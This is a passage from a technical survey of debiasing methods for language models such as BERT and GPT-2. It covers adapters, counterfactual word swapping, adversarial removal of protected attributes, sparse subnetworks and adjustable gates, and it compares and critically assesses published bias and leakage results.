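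| BERT, gender | 57.25 | 56.11 | 51.68 | 60.28 | 56.43 | 56.04 |
| GPT-2, gender | 56.87 | 55.88 | 52.29 | 62.65 | 61.88 | 60.33 |
| BERT, race | 62.33 | 57.65 | 57.20 | 57.03 | 57.67 | 59.10 |
| GPT-2, race | 59.69 | 60.04 | 61.28 | 58.90 | 56.68 | 57.77 |
| BERT, religion | 62.86 | 65.33 | 68.00 | 59.70 | 60.76 | 58.93 |
| GPT-2, religion | 62.86 | 54.86 | 62.10 | 63.26 | 64.36 | 62.05 |

On gender, the adapter beat full fine-tuning every time. It also harmed GPT-2's language modeling less. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 29.7 to 35.3 with the adapter and to 81.8 with full fine-tuning.

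On race and religion, the adapter made three of the eight scores worse, and most of its improvements were small. One of the three rose from 62.86 to 68.00, a difference of only about five of the 105 test sentences, and the standard deviation between runs was 4.33 points. Prompt tuning did far worse on the same test, at 83.05, which is hard to attribute to chance.

Xie and Lukasiewicz suggest that the word lists are to blame. Their lists for race and religion have only six sets of three words each, and several of the words are ambiguous. For example, "black" and "white" often refer to colours rather than race. One set matches "africa", "america" and "china", so swapping these words can produce text that places a country on the wrong continent.

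Most of the evidence is against the other obvious explanation, that the adapters were too small. The adapters in these rows had inner widths of 192 or 384, compared with 16 for gender. Full fine-tuning, which isn't limited by adapter size, made five of the eight scores worse.

On religion, the adapter hardly changed GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs score, while full fine-tuning lowered it to 54.86. This is the only case that might suggest a capacity problem, but poor settings are a likelier cause. Prompt tuning reached 58.29 with about 295,000 trainable weights, far fewer than the adapter's roughly 7 million. Xie and Lukasiewicz chose learning rates by how well the model predicted text, and the rate they chose for this adapter was a hundredth of the one for race.

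None of this tests the word lists directly, because Xie and Lukasiewicz never varied them. Jain, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *MAFIA*, did use longer ones. They collected terms from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model propose a partner for each. After dropping rare words they had 156 pairs for race and 86 for religion. With adapters only 48 wide, all four of BERT's scores improved:

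- On race, StereoSet fell from 57.03 to 51.87 and CrowS-Pairs from 62.33 to 58.92.
- On religion, StereoSet fell from 59.71 to 55.31 and CrowS-Pairs from 62.86 to 60.00.

So a much smaller adapter did better with more words, as the word-list explanation would predict.

But the language-modelling score on StereoSet fell from 84 to about 80, so damage to the model may account for some of the improvement. The CrowS-Pairs gain on religion is three sentences out of 105. The longer word lists are no cleaner than the shorter ones, since the list for race pairs "knife" with "spoon" and "Burgundy" with "pink". If the lists explain the results, their length seems to matter more than their noise.

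How the text is divided also matters. In single runs on gender bias, Xie and Lukasiewicz trained a GPT-2 adapter on the same Wikipedia text, split either into sentences or into blocks of 1,024 tokens. The adapter scored 51.15 on CrowS-Pairs with sentences and 59.92 with blocks, which is worse than the original model. They suspect that a few swapped words have little effect on the training loss when it is averaged over a long block.

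### The effect on factual recall

An adapter leaves the pre-trained weights frozen but still changes the model's answers. Lauscher and colleagues' argument that an adapter preserves everything the model learned in pre-training is therefore true only of the weights. Xie and Lukasiewicz checked for changes in the answers on LAMA, four collections of factual statements with a missing word, by counting how often the right word was among the model's ten most likely guesses.

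With the gender adapter, BERT's result on one collection, Google-RE, fell from 28.7% to 22.0%, so it lost almost a quarter of the facts it used to get right. Full fine-tuning lowered the result about as much, to 21.4%. The losses on the other three collections were smaller, between 0.3 and 5.2 points. GPT-2 improved slightly on all four, perhaps because the training text came from Wikipedia, which is full of facts. These figures come from one run each. They provide no evidence that freezing the backbone protects factual recall better than full fine-tuning does while the adapter is attached, though detaching it restores the old answers.

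### Training for a task afterwards

Developers usually train a model like BERT further for a particular task, and this can undo the debiasing. Lauscher and colleagues trained the debiased model on increasing amounts of data for the inference task, updating the backbone and the adapter together. The model was still much fairer than ordinary BERT after 10,000 examples, but it had lost most of that advantage by 25,000, an effect they call fairness forgetting. The good result on Bias-STS-B in the table above came after training on only 5,749 examples, so it may not hold for tasks with more training data.

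To fix this, they froze both the backbone and the debiasing adapter and trained a separate task adapter on top. The share of correct answers on Bias-NLI rose from 12.7% to 55.7%, while accuracy on the task fell from 84.1% to 81.3%. But they didn't test a task adapter without the debiasing adapter, so some of the gain may come from training fewer weights on the task.

Jain and colleagues made that comparison on sentence similarity. With a task adapter alone, BERT's average gap between gender groups was 0.18, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.78. Adding a frozen gender adapter underneath halved the gap to 0.09 but lowered the correlation to 0.66. The model now gave nearly every sentence pair the same rating. On a scale from 0 to 5, it rated the similarity of "A man is flying a plane" and "A train has crashed into a valley" at 3.16, which is much too high, while ordinary BERT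 gave 1.25. Replacing "man" with "woman" barely changed the debiased model's rating, to 3.19, but raised ordinary BERT's to 1.79.

Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal (2023) tried the opposite arrangement in *PEFTDebias*. They trained a module on swapped text, froze it, and then trained the whole backbone either to guess people's occupations from short biographies or to detect hate speech.

| Method | Gender gap, occupations | Racial gap, hate speech |
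|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13.05 | 1.01 |
| Debiasing by full fine-tuning first | 12.86 | 1.07 |
| Frozen bottleneck adapter | 13.22 | 0.78 |
| Frozen LoRA | 13.67 | 0.73 |
| Frozen prompt | 11.98 | 0.54 |

The gender gap is the difference in how often the classifier recognises the right occupation, and the racial gap is the difference in how often it flags harmless posts as hateful. Agarwal and colleagues describe the modules as effective, but the adapter and LoRA left the gender gap slightly larger than it was without debiasing. Before the task training, the same adapter had, however, improved BERT's CrowS-Pairs score from 57.25 to 53.82. Prompt tuning did best on both tasks.

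Freezing the adapter can fail because task training keeps changing the backbone around it. The toy adapter in the opening section evened out the first two entries of a vector. If task training moves the gender information to the third entry, the adapter will still even out the first two, but this will no longer remove the gender information.

The model may also relearn the bias from the task data. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this with RoBERTa on classifying occupations and toxic comments. They debiased the model with SentenceDebias, rather than adapters or swapped text, and then retrained all the weights. However strong the debiasing was, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a biography with "he" as from one with "she". A RoBERTa trained on the task without pre-training showed much the same pattern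 of bias across occupations.

The share of women's biographies in each occupation predicted the final bias much better than the bias of the pre-trained model did. Yet evening out those shares hardly helped, presumably because women's and men's biographies differ in more than their pronouns. Steed and colleagues advise developers to work more on the quality of the task data. Their result doesn't rule out that the effect of debiasing would last longer with a frozen adapter, but a task adapter on top of it would still learn from the same biographies.

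Two other papers limit this conclusion. In experiments on four tasks, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) found that debiasing a model before task training can reduce its bias afterwards. Many current systems skip task training and give the model instructions instead. For such systems, *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that the original bias carries over, with a correlation of at least 0.94 for gender when models had to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Debiasing the model itself may therefore matter more for prompted models than it did for BERT.

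### Several biases at once

The storage calculations in the previous section depend on debiasing adapters working together. Jain and colleagues tested this by training four, for gender, race, religion and profession. They froze all four, then trained a fusion layer to mix their outputs and a task adapter on top. On sentence similarity, this system, MAFIA, had an average gap of 0.07, compared with 0.11 for BERT, and its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.84. It gave sensible ratings of 1.35 and 1.45 for the man and the woman flying planes.

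But combining fewer adapters often widened the gaps. With only the gender and race adapters, the gender gap was 0.28, higher than BERT's 0.18 and three times that of the gender adapter alone. Of the eleven combinations tried on BERT, seven had a larger average gap than BERT without debiasing. On XLM-R, a multilingual model, fusing all four adapters raised the gender gap from 0.11 to 0.46, although the original XLM-R was so poor at the task that its small gap means little.

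The fusion layer trains only on the task, so its training does not reward keeping the debiasing. That may be why the results are erratic. A developer who adds or removes one adapter would have to measure every bias again.

### Newer models

All these experiments with adapters used BERT, GPT-2 and related models, but the method is still in use. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package for fairness work, includes ADELE, and *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) uses counterfactual augmentation as a baseline for a newer technique.

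Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, argue that simply swapping gendered words harms a model's language because the swapped sentences are too unlike the text it was trained on. They therefore swap the words and then use a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to rewrite each sentence with more context. They discard the rewritten sentences for which the smaller model's uncertainty about meaning is highest, for example the top 30%.

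They fine-tuned five models on the result, including Llama-3.2-1B, and report less gender bias than with plain swapping and no loss of language ability. They tested the Llama model only on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, so it is unclear whether the improvement would last after training for a task. Since the method changes only the text, a developer could also train an adapter on that text.

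## Training an adapter to hide a protected attribute

Training on text with gendered words swapped evens out a model's predictions across genders but leaves gender in its representations. It also requires a list of words to swap, which nobody can write for an attribute like the age of a tweet's author. A more direct method penalises the adapter whenever a classifier can predict the attribute from the representation. This requires training texts labelled with the attribute, but no word list.

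### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, two classifiers receive the same representation h. The task classifier c predicts the task label y, such as a person's occupation. The adversary, adv, predicts the protected attribute z, such as gender. Let L be the penalty −ln(p) from the previous section, where p is the probability that a classifier gives to the correct answer. Training then does two things at once:

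- It adjusts the adversary to make L(adv(h), z) as small as possible.
- It adjusts the adapter and the task classifier to make L(c(h), y) − λL(adv(h), z) as small as possible.

Because of the minus sign, training changes the adapter to make the adversary's guesses worse. The strength factor λ sets how much this counts relative to the task.

A gradient reversal layer between h and the adversary lets ordinary training software train the adversary and the adapter against each other in one pass. The layer leaves h unchanged in the forward direction and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward direction, so the adversary gets its normal gradient while everything below the layer gets the reversed one. When the backbone is frozen, the reversed gradient still passes through the frozen layers but changes only the adapter.

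Suppose h is a single number, 1.1, from which the adversary computes a 75% probability that the author is a woman. The author is a woman, so the adversary's penalty is −ln(0.75) = 0.29. Raising h would lower this penalty, so ordinary training would raise h. The reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient, so training lowers h instead. If a step with λ = 1 takes h to 1.0, the adversary's estimate falls to 73%. With λ = 2, the change in h is twice as large, which takes h to 0.9 and the estimate to 71%.

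A large λ can reduce accuracy on the task to chance. Elazar and Goldberg, in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small network to classify the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race. It classified about 64% to 66% of the tweets correctly with λ between 0.5 and 3, but only 50% with λ = 5.

### DAM

Kumar and colleagues' system, DAM (Debiasing with Adapter Modules), applies this method to adapters in three stages, with the backbone frozen throughout:

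1. They train a task adapter on the task alone.
2. They train one debiasing adapter for each protected attribute, using only the reversed loss from that attribute's adversary. The task plays no part.
3. They freeze all these adapters and train a fusion layer to combine them, using the task loss and all the reversed losses together.

The fusion layer comes from AdapterFusion, a method for sharing knowledge between tasks. In each layer of the model, every adapter receives the same vector u and produces its own output. The fusion layer compares u with each output, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and passes on the weighted sum. The operator can restore the model without debiasing by using the task adapter's output and skipping the fusion layer.

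Kumar and colleagues found that the task adapter's mixing weight was close to 1 and the debiasing adapters' weights were only slightly above 0. Mixing alone would therefore barely change the task adapter's output, and the result would reveal nearly as much about gender. But the fusion layer seems to transform the adapters' outputs before mixing them, because the published number of trained parameters, 24,806,414, matches exactly if each fusion layer includes a trainable matrix for this. That matrix could remove gender from the task adapter's output by itself.

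So it is unclear how much the debiasing adapters contribute. In the second stage, an adapter could satisfy its training objective by discarding all information, which would make it useless for the task and might explain the small weights. Kumar and colleagues did not compare DAM with a fusion layer given only the task adapter. They hope people will share debiasing adapters as ready-made parts, but that depends on how much the adapters contribute.

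### What new probes could still predict

Kumar and colleagues tested DAM on three data sets:

- **Biographies.** The model chooses one of 28 occupations for each of about 430,000 short biographies, from which names and pronouns have been removed. The protected attribute is gender.
- **Hate speech.** The model sorts about 62,000 tweets into normal, spam, abusive and hateful. The protected attribute is race, which another program guessed from the dialect of the tweet.
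- **Mentions.** The model decides whether each of about 200,000 tweets originally mentioned another user. The protected attributes are gender and age.

To measure leakage, they froze each finished model, trained five new probes with one hidden layer each, and reported the result of the most successful one, rather than relying on the adversary's own accuracy. The figures below are averages over three runs on BERT-base. Leakage is balanced accuracy, so chance is 50.

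| Method | Occupation accuracy | Gender leakage | Hate speech accuracy | Race leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.07 | 67.15 | 84.83 | 95.87 |
| Full fine-tuning with adversary | 84.21 | 58.35 | 84.15 | 72.95 |
| Task adapter | 84.84 | 67.80 | 82.25 | 95.89 |
| One adapter for task and adversary | 84.40 | 60.94 | 83.30 | 77.97 |
| DAM | 84.86 | 58.93 | 84.76 | 73.54 |
| INLP | 66.25 | 50.51 | 71.63 | 69.87 |

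DAM roughly halved the leakage above chance without any loss of accuracy. Gender leakage fell from 17.8 points above chance to 8.9, and race leakage fell from 45.9 to 23.5. But a probe could still identify the dialect group 73.54% of the time, which is far above chance.

Full fine-tuning with the same adversary also removed about half. It leaked 0.6 points less than DAM in both columns, which is within the variation between runs. So on these tasks, freezing the backbone did little or no harm to the hiding, and DAM has the advantage that it can be switched off.

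INLP (iterative null-space projection) works on finished vectors. It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then removes the direction that the classifier relies on from the vectors. It repeats these two steps with a new classifier each time. In the toy example from the opening section, the vectors (2, 1, 0, 4) and (1, 2, 0, 4) differ only along the direction (1, −1, 0, 0). Removing that direction turns both into (1.5, 1.5, 0, 4), which is also the toy adapter's result.

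On the biographies, INLP reduced gender leakage almost to chance, but accuracy fell by nearly 19 points. On the hate speech task, its accuracy was 71.63%, below the 73% that a program would get by labeling every tweet "normal".

INLP can also fail in the opposite way, by removing too little. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, used it on biographies too. Accuracy stayed at 82.3%, but leakage only fell from 98.0% to 97.6%. Their probe was non-linear, and they say INLP did poorly because it removes only linear traces of the attribute. Kumar and colleagues also used non-linear probes, so differences in set-up, such as how many directions each team removed, must also have contributed to the different results.

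### Gender and age together

The mentions task shows whether DAM can hide two attributes at once. There are five age groups, so chance is 20 for age.

| Method | Accuracy | Gender leakage | Age leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task adapter | 92.34 | 70.00 | 42.93 |
| DAM, gender only | 92.32 | 52.75 | 28.12 |
| DAM, age only | 92.06 | 59.18 | 21.24 |
| DAM, both | 92.44 | 51.58 | 21.95 |
| One adapter, both adversaries | 89.91 | 52.92 | 21.79 |
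| Full fine-tuning, both adversaries | 92.39 | 51.96 | 27.43 |

With both debiasing adapters, DAM came within two points of chance on each attribute. Hiding one attribute also partly hid the other, presumably because the two are correlated in these tweets.

A single adapter trained against both adversaries hid gender and age about as well as DAM but lost 2.4 points of accuracy. Full fine-tuning kept its accuracy but leaked more about age. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that a model trained on both aims at once forgets one of them. The evidence is weak on BERT-base, where the age figure for full fine-tuning had a standard deviation of 5.4 points between runs. It is stronger on the smaller BERT-Mini, where full fine-tuning leaked 59.13 on gender and 24.93 on age, compared with 53.28 and 21.91 for DAM, and the variation was small.

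DAM did better here than MAFIA, the system in the previous section whose combined adapters often widened the gaps between groups. A likely reason is that DAM's fusion layer was trained with the adversaries as well as on the task, whereas MAFIA's was trained only on the task. However, DAM needs a new fusion layer for each combination of attributes, and the three DAM rows in the table are separately trained systems. An operator who wants to switch the removal of gender and age on and off independently must therefore train and store several fusion layers, one for each combination.

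### Sparse subnetworks

A method that only adds changes to the weights avoids this extra training. In *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2023) store the changes that hide an attribute as a set of differences δ, nearly all of them zero. The debiased model uses θ + δ, where θ is the weights of a model trained for the task. To hide two attributes, the operator uses θ + δ_gender + δ_age. Like a merged LoRA, δ doesn't slow the model down, and subtracting it restores the original.

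Training δ uses three losses: the task loss, the adversary's reversed loss, and a penalty on the number of nonzero entries in δ. Gradient descent cannot minimise this count directly, so the method gives every weight a trainable mask close to 0 or 1 and penalises the masks instead. It then keeps only the largest changes, which affect at most 1% of BERT-base's weights.

Hauzenberger and colleagues tried two versions. In the post-hoc version, they fine-tuned BERT on the task, froze it, and then trained the subnetworks. In the parallel version, they trained BERT on the task at the same time as the subnetworks, so a developer can't add this version to a finished model.

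| Method | Gender leakage, biographies | Race leakage, hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 67.2 | 93.0 |
| Full fine-tuning with adversary | 56.9 | 84.5 |
| Adapter with adversary | 60.8 | 65.6 |
| Subnetwork, post-hoc | 61.6 | 66.0 |
| Subnetwork, parallel | 53.7 | 75.4 |

Accuracy differed little between these methods. The parallel subnetwork was best on biographies and the adapter was best on tweets. Hauzenberger and colleagues advise caution about the tweet results, which varied a lot between runs.

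Comparisons of leakage are also only safe within a single paper. Full fine-tuning with an adversary left race leakage at 84.5 here but at 72.95 in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, although both used BERT-base and the same collection of tweets. That gap is larger than many of the differences between methods.

On the mentions task, combining two separately trained subnetworks worked without further training. In the post-hoc version, the gender subnetwork alone gave a gender leakage of 57.0, and the age subnetwork alone gave an age leakage of 31.7. Adding both gave 57.7 and 32.0. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.3%. This result covers only one data set and two attributes, and age leakage remained well above its chance level of 20.

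The subnetworks differed greatly in size. In the parallel version, hiding gender on the mentions task changed 0.01% of BERT's weights, about 11,000, while hiding age changed the full 1% allowed. For age, the changes were mostly in the top layers.

Hauzenberger and colleagues also replaced the adversary with a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between the two groups' vectors. The penalty generally hid the protected attribute less well than the adversary did. On biographies, for example, the parallel subnetwork's leakage was 58.8 with the penalty and 53.7 with the adversary.

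### Hiding attributes without labels

The methods described so far require labels for the protected attribute, which developers often lack. *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization* (Masoudian, Frohman and colleagues, 2024) trains an adapter without them. The method moves the vectors of all texts with the same task label closer together. If every surgeon's biography produced the same vector, a probe could not use it to tell female surgeons from male ones, or old from young.

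For each class, such as surgeons, the method keeps a centre, the average of that class's recent vectors. The total loss is

L_total = L_t + λL_r + L_c

L_t is the ordinary task loss. L_r is the sum of the distances from each vector to the centre of its class, and λ (0.1 in the experiments) sets its weight. L_c is the task loss for the centres, which the classifier must also label correctly. Leaving out both L_c and the memory of earlier centres lowered accuracy on biographies from 84.0% to 80.2%.

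These are the results on BERT-base, with one label-free adapter for both attributes of the mentions task:

| Method | Gender, biographies | Race, hate speech | Gender, mentions | Age, mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task adapter | 67.0 | 93.3 | 70.7 | 42.4 |
| Adapter with adversary | 61.9 | 75.6 | 54.2 | 21.7 |
| Label-free adapter | 59.2 | 66.7 | 54.4 | 21.9 |

The label-free adapter matched or beat the adversarial one in every case. Its accuracy was 0.3 points lower than the task adapter's on biographies and 1.1 points lower on mentions, but 1.7 points higher on hate speech.

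Two drawbacks follow from the method's design. The method removes whatever does not help the task, so the operator can't choose to hide gender and keep age. It also can't hide what the task label reveals. If most nurses in the data are women, anyone who can read "nurse" from a vector can guess the gender. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of inference imputation. Imputation needs only the task label, so no change to the vectors can prevent it if they still reveal the label.

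Masoudian and colleagues also tested whether debiasing BERT beforehand would make such an adapter unnecessary. They trained an ordinary task adapter on a version of BERT that other researchers had already debiased for gender, then probed the result. Gender leakage was lower than with ordinary BERT on biographies (64.5 compared with 67.0) but higher on mentions (73.7 compared with 70.7). The earlier debiasing was meant to make predictions fairer rather than to hide gender, which may be why it had so little effect on the probe results.

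### How hiding fails

An adversary's accuracy falling to chance is poor evidence that the attribute is gone. In one of Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, the adversary's accuracy ended at 49.0%. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same data, and it reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in training, it reached 59.7%. In three other experiments, new classifiers reached 57% to 63% after the adversary had ended near 50%.

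Strengthening the adversary helped only sometimes. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the task. In a harder test, 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one racial group, and 80% of those with the other sentiment came from the other group. The new classifier reached 60.6% accuracy against a network trained with the standard adversary and 68.7% against one trained with a much larger adversary.

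Newer methods have the same problem. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that existing methods for erasing an attribute remain vulnerable to non-linear probes. It proposes a method that resists such probes, but that method also loses some usefulness for the task as it removes more of the attribute. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that training against non-linear adversaries often leaves the erasure incomplete and can be unstable.

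A linear probe can be at chance even when the attribute is easy to read. Suppose a model must tell nurses from surgeons, and each vector has been reduced to a single number:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 4 (80 people) | 10 (20 people) |
| Surgeons | −6 (20 people) | 0 (80 people) |

The average for women is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−6) = 2, and the average for men is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. Because the averages are equal, the best linear probe for gender does no better than a constant guess. But someone who knows that a person is a nurse can tell the person's gender from the number.

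He and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They applied LEACE, a method that makes the two groups' average vectors equal, to vectors from chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube. Chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a probe trained on all the patients did worse than guessing from the diagnosis. He and colleagues also prove that when the task and the attribute are correlated, no method can make the attribute linearly unreadable both overall and within each task label without removing all linear information about the task. A developer therefore has to decide whether it matters more to hide the attribute overall or within each task label, and run the probe to test for that.

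Leakage figures may also not hold on new data. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, repeated part of Elazar and Goldberg's study and tested the probes on other texts. Without adversarial training, a probe predicted the author's age with 67.86% accuracy on tweets from the original collection, but with only 50% to 51% on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media. The probe had apparently learned accidental patterns in the original sample. Adversarial training did not always help on new texts, and on blogs it raised the age probe's accuracy from 50.63% to 55.12%.

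Barrett and colleagues conclude that the original leakage would not bias decisions about new texts. This conclusion is reasonable for a model used elsewhere, but it does not rule out an attack. They tested old probes on the new texts, and an attacker could train a new probe on those texts.

Their finding matters for the adapter results above because the mentions task uses tweets from the same collection, which has only 436 authors with up to 1,000 tweets each. Kumar and colleagues split the tweets at random, so many authors probably appear in both the training and the test data. A probe could then do well by recognising individual authors, and an adapter could look successful by hiding those authors' habits rather than general signs of gender or age. Barrett and colleagues used different authors in their new test set from those in the training data.

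A model can hide an attribute well and still make more mistakes about one group. Shen and colleagues compared leakage with the equal opportunity gap, here the difference between groups in how often the model recognises the correct label, combined over all labels. They trained small networks on vectors from fixed text encoders, without adapters. Their method, contrastive learning, pushes the vectors of different groups to mix. For comparison, they included a model that is given the protected attribute and uses it to correct its predictions.

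| Method | Race leakage, tweets | Gap, tweets | Gender leakage, biographies | Gap, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 87.9 | 38.8 | 98.0 | 14.9 |
| Adversarial training | 78.8 | 9.6 | 88.6 | 9.4 |
| Contrastive learning | 54.2 | 11.9 | 76.3 | 15.7 |
| Model given the attribute | 100.0 | 9.9 | 100.0 | 9.6 |

On biographies, contrastive learning hid gender best but left a slightly wider gap between groups than no debiasing did. The model that was given the attribute did not hide it, yet had one of the smallest gaps. Across the eight methods tested, the correlation between hiding the attribute and treating groups equally was 0.07 on tweets and −0.22 on biographies.

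The example of nurses and surgeons shows one way this can happen. Female nurses are at 4, male surgeons at 0, and male nurses at 10. In real data the numbers would vary from person to person, so a classifier with its threshold at 2 would misclassify many more female nurses than male nurses as surgeons. The female nurses are so close to the threshold because the averages are equal, which hides gender from a linear probe.

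Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that DAM does not directly address differences in accuracy between groups. They report accuracy only for all groups combined, so a company cannot tell from their results whether its adapted model recognises female surgeons as often as male ones.

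## Adjusting an adapter's effect at run time

DAM, the system from the previous section, would let a search engine hide gender for a query about becoming a CEO and keep it for one about early signs of pregnancy. But an operator may want to hide a property only partly, or may not know which inputs need correcting. Researchers have therefore built modules with adjustable strength, and modules that a detector switches on for particular inputs. An operator can also subtract a trained module instead of adding it. For example, subtracting a module trained on toxic text makes a model less toxic.

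### A gate with adjustable strength

Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, introduce ConGater, short for controllable gate adapter. An ordinary adapter adds a correction to the vector h, whereas ConGater multiplies each entry of h by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate. A small two-layer network reads h and computes a score x for each entry. The gate is then

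gate = 1 − log₂(ω + 1) / (1 + e^x)

The operator sets ω anywhere from 0 to 1. At ω = 0 the logarithm is 0, so every gate is exactly 1 whatever the scores are, and h passes through unchanged. At ω = 1 the logarithm is 1, and the gate becomes the standard sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. For an entry with a score of −3, the gate is:

- 1 at ω = 0
- 1 − 0.585/1.050 = 0.44 at ω = 0.5
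- 1 − 1/1.050 = 0.05 at ω = 1

So if the entry is 2, ConGater passes on 2, 0.89 or 0.09. Within a single layer, ω = 0.5 applies 58% of the full correction, and ω = 0.41 applies half of it. The relation is less simple across the whole model, because each layer's scores depend on the output of the layers below.

Training alternates between two steps. The first sets ω to 0 and trains the model on the task. The second sets ω to 1, freezes the model's weights, and trains only the gates, using the task loss and an adversary. In their experiments, Masoudian and colleagues trained all of BERT's layers in the first step, so setting ω to 0 restores the model trained for the task, not the original pre-trained BERT.

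These are the results on BERT-base with ω = 1 on the same three tasks as in the previous section. Chance is 50 for gender and race and 20 for age.

| Method | Occupation accuracy | Gender leakage | Hate speech accuracy | Race leakage | Mentions accuracy | Age leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 84.6 | 67.3 | 81.0 | 92.9 | 93.6 | 42.3 |
| Full fine-tuning with adversary | 84.0 | 60.8 | 81.0 | 84.4 | 92.4 | 31.3 |
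| Adapter with adversary | 84.2 | 61.9 | 79.8 | 75.6 | 92.1 | 21.7 |
| ConGater, ω = 1 | 85.0 | 58.7 | 81.0 | 67.5 | 93.8 | 21.3 |

ConGater leaked least in all three columns and lost no accuracy. It was more accurate than the adapter, possibly just because it trains the whole backbone on the task, which the adapter method doesn't do. Training the backbone can't explain why ConGater also leaked less than full fine-tuning with an adversary.

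Masoudian and colleagues trained new probes at each of several settings of ω and found that leakage fell continuously as ω rose on all three tasks, while accuracy stayed roughly level. The intermediate settings might have behaved erratically, because training never used a value of ω between 0 and 1.

Individual decisions changed as ω rose, even though the average stayed stable. Raising ω corrected the model's label for one female physician, whom it had first labelled a nurse, but changed another's from the right label to "nurse". On biographies and hate speech, the average gap between groups in how often the model recognised the right label fell only slightly. More debiasing therefore doesn't guarantee a better decision for every person or much fairer decisions overall.

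ConGater can also control two attributes at once by multiplying their gates. Unlike DAM, it needs no separately trained fusion layer for each combination of settings. But in a preliminary test on the mentions task, changing the setting for gender also changed how much the vectors revealed about age, and vice versa, so an operator would have to test the settings together. One of the best combinations for hiding both was 1 for age and only 0.1 for gender.

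### Search results at different strengths

For search, Masoudian and colleagues used 215 queries whose results should be gender-neutral and a collection of 8.8 million passages. They replaced the adversary with a penalty for ranking passages with gendered words too high. The table gives relevance and neutrality scores for the top ten results. Relevance is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, averaged over the queries. Neutrality compares the results with the most neutral ones available, and 1 is ideal.

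| Model | Relevance | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no penalty | 0.234 | 0.904 |
| Full fine-tuning, penalty 5 | 0.183 | 0.943 |
| Full fine-tuning, penalty 20 | 0.079 | 0.972 |
| Adapter, penalty 20 | 0.023 | 0.965 |
| ConGater, ω = 0 | 0.234 | 0.903 |
| ConGater, ω = 0.4 | 0.227 | 0.917 |
| ConGater, ω = 0.8 | 0.208 | 0.942 |
| ConGater, ω = 1 | 0.168 | 0.970 |

The four ConGater rows come from a single trained model, while each of the other rows required its own training run. At about the same neutrality, ConGater's results were more than twice as relevant as those from full fine-tuning with the strongest penalty. However, relevance fell more when the setting went from 0.8 to 1 than when it went from 0 to 0.8.

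All 215 queries were ones that should return neutral results, so the experiment doesn't test the pregnancy query. ConGater would let a search engine set ω to 0 for that query, but the search engine would need another way to recognise when to do so.

### Correcting only some inputs

*FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) uses a detector to determine when to apply a LoRA module. The detector is a small classifier that takes a representation from inside the model and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for membership of a disadvantaged group. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system adds the module's correction to the model's weights for that input. Otherwise it uses the original model. A search engine would need a different detector to identify types of query.

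The detector learns from examples labelled with their group, using the ordinary penalty for wrong guesses. The LoRA module has a loss of its own:

loss = max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + margin)

Here a is the vector of an input from the disadvantaged group, and D is the distance between two vectors. The vector p is the average vector of inputs from the other group with the same task label, and n is the average vector of inputs with a different task label. One test was to recognise men in celebrity photographs, with blond people as the disadvantaged group. For a blond man, p is the average for men who are not blond, and n is the average for women. If his vector is a distance of 3 from p and 2 from n, and the margin is 0.5, the loss is 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5. Training moves his vector until it is at least 0.5 closer to p than to n.

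In the second test, the model classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The "group" was sentence pairs with words such as "not", because models tend to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. Neither attribute is protected in the usual sense.

| Method | Photographs: overall accuracy | Worst group | Sentences: overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
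| Ordinary training | 95.8 | 77.9 | 82.6 | 67.3 |
| GroupDRO | 94.0 | 87.4 | 80.8 | 78.2 |
| FairNet, no group labels | 95.8 | 82.3 | 82.5 | 73.1 |
| FairNet, some group labels in training | 95.9 | 86.5 | 82.6 | 76.5 |
| FairNet, true group always known | 95.9 | 88.2 | 82.6 | 78.5 |

GroupDRO is a training method that minimises error on whichever group currently has the highest error. It did well on that group but lowered overall accuracy by almost two points, while FairNet barely lowered it.

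The best FairNet row is for the least practical version, which has no trained detector and must be given the true group of every input, even after deployment. The version without group labels treats inputs with unusual vectors as the disadvantaged group. It found 74% of the blond people in the photographs and wrongly flagged 8% of the others. Even a few labels help. Worst-group accuracy was 81.9% with labels on 163 photographs (0.1% of the training set), 84.7% with labels on 1%, and 86.0% with labels on all of them.

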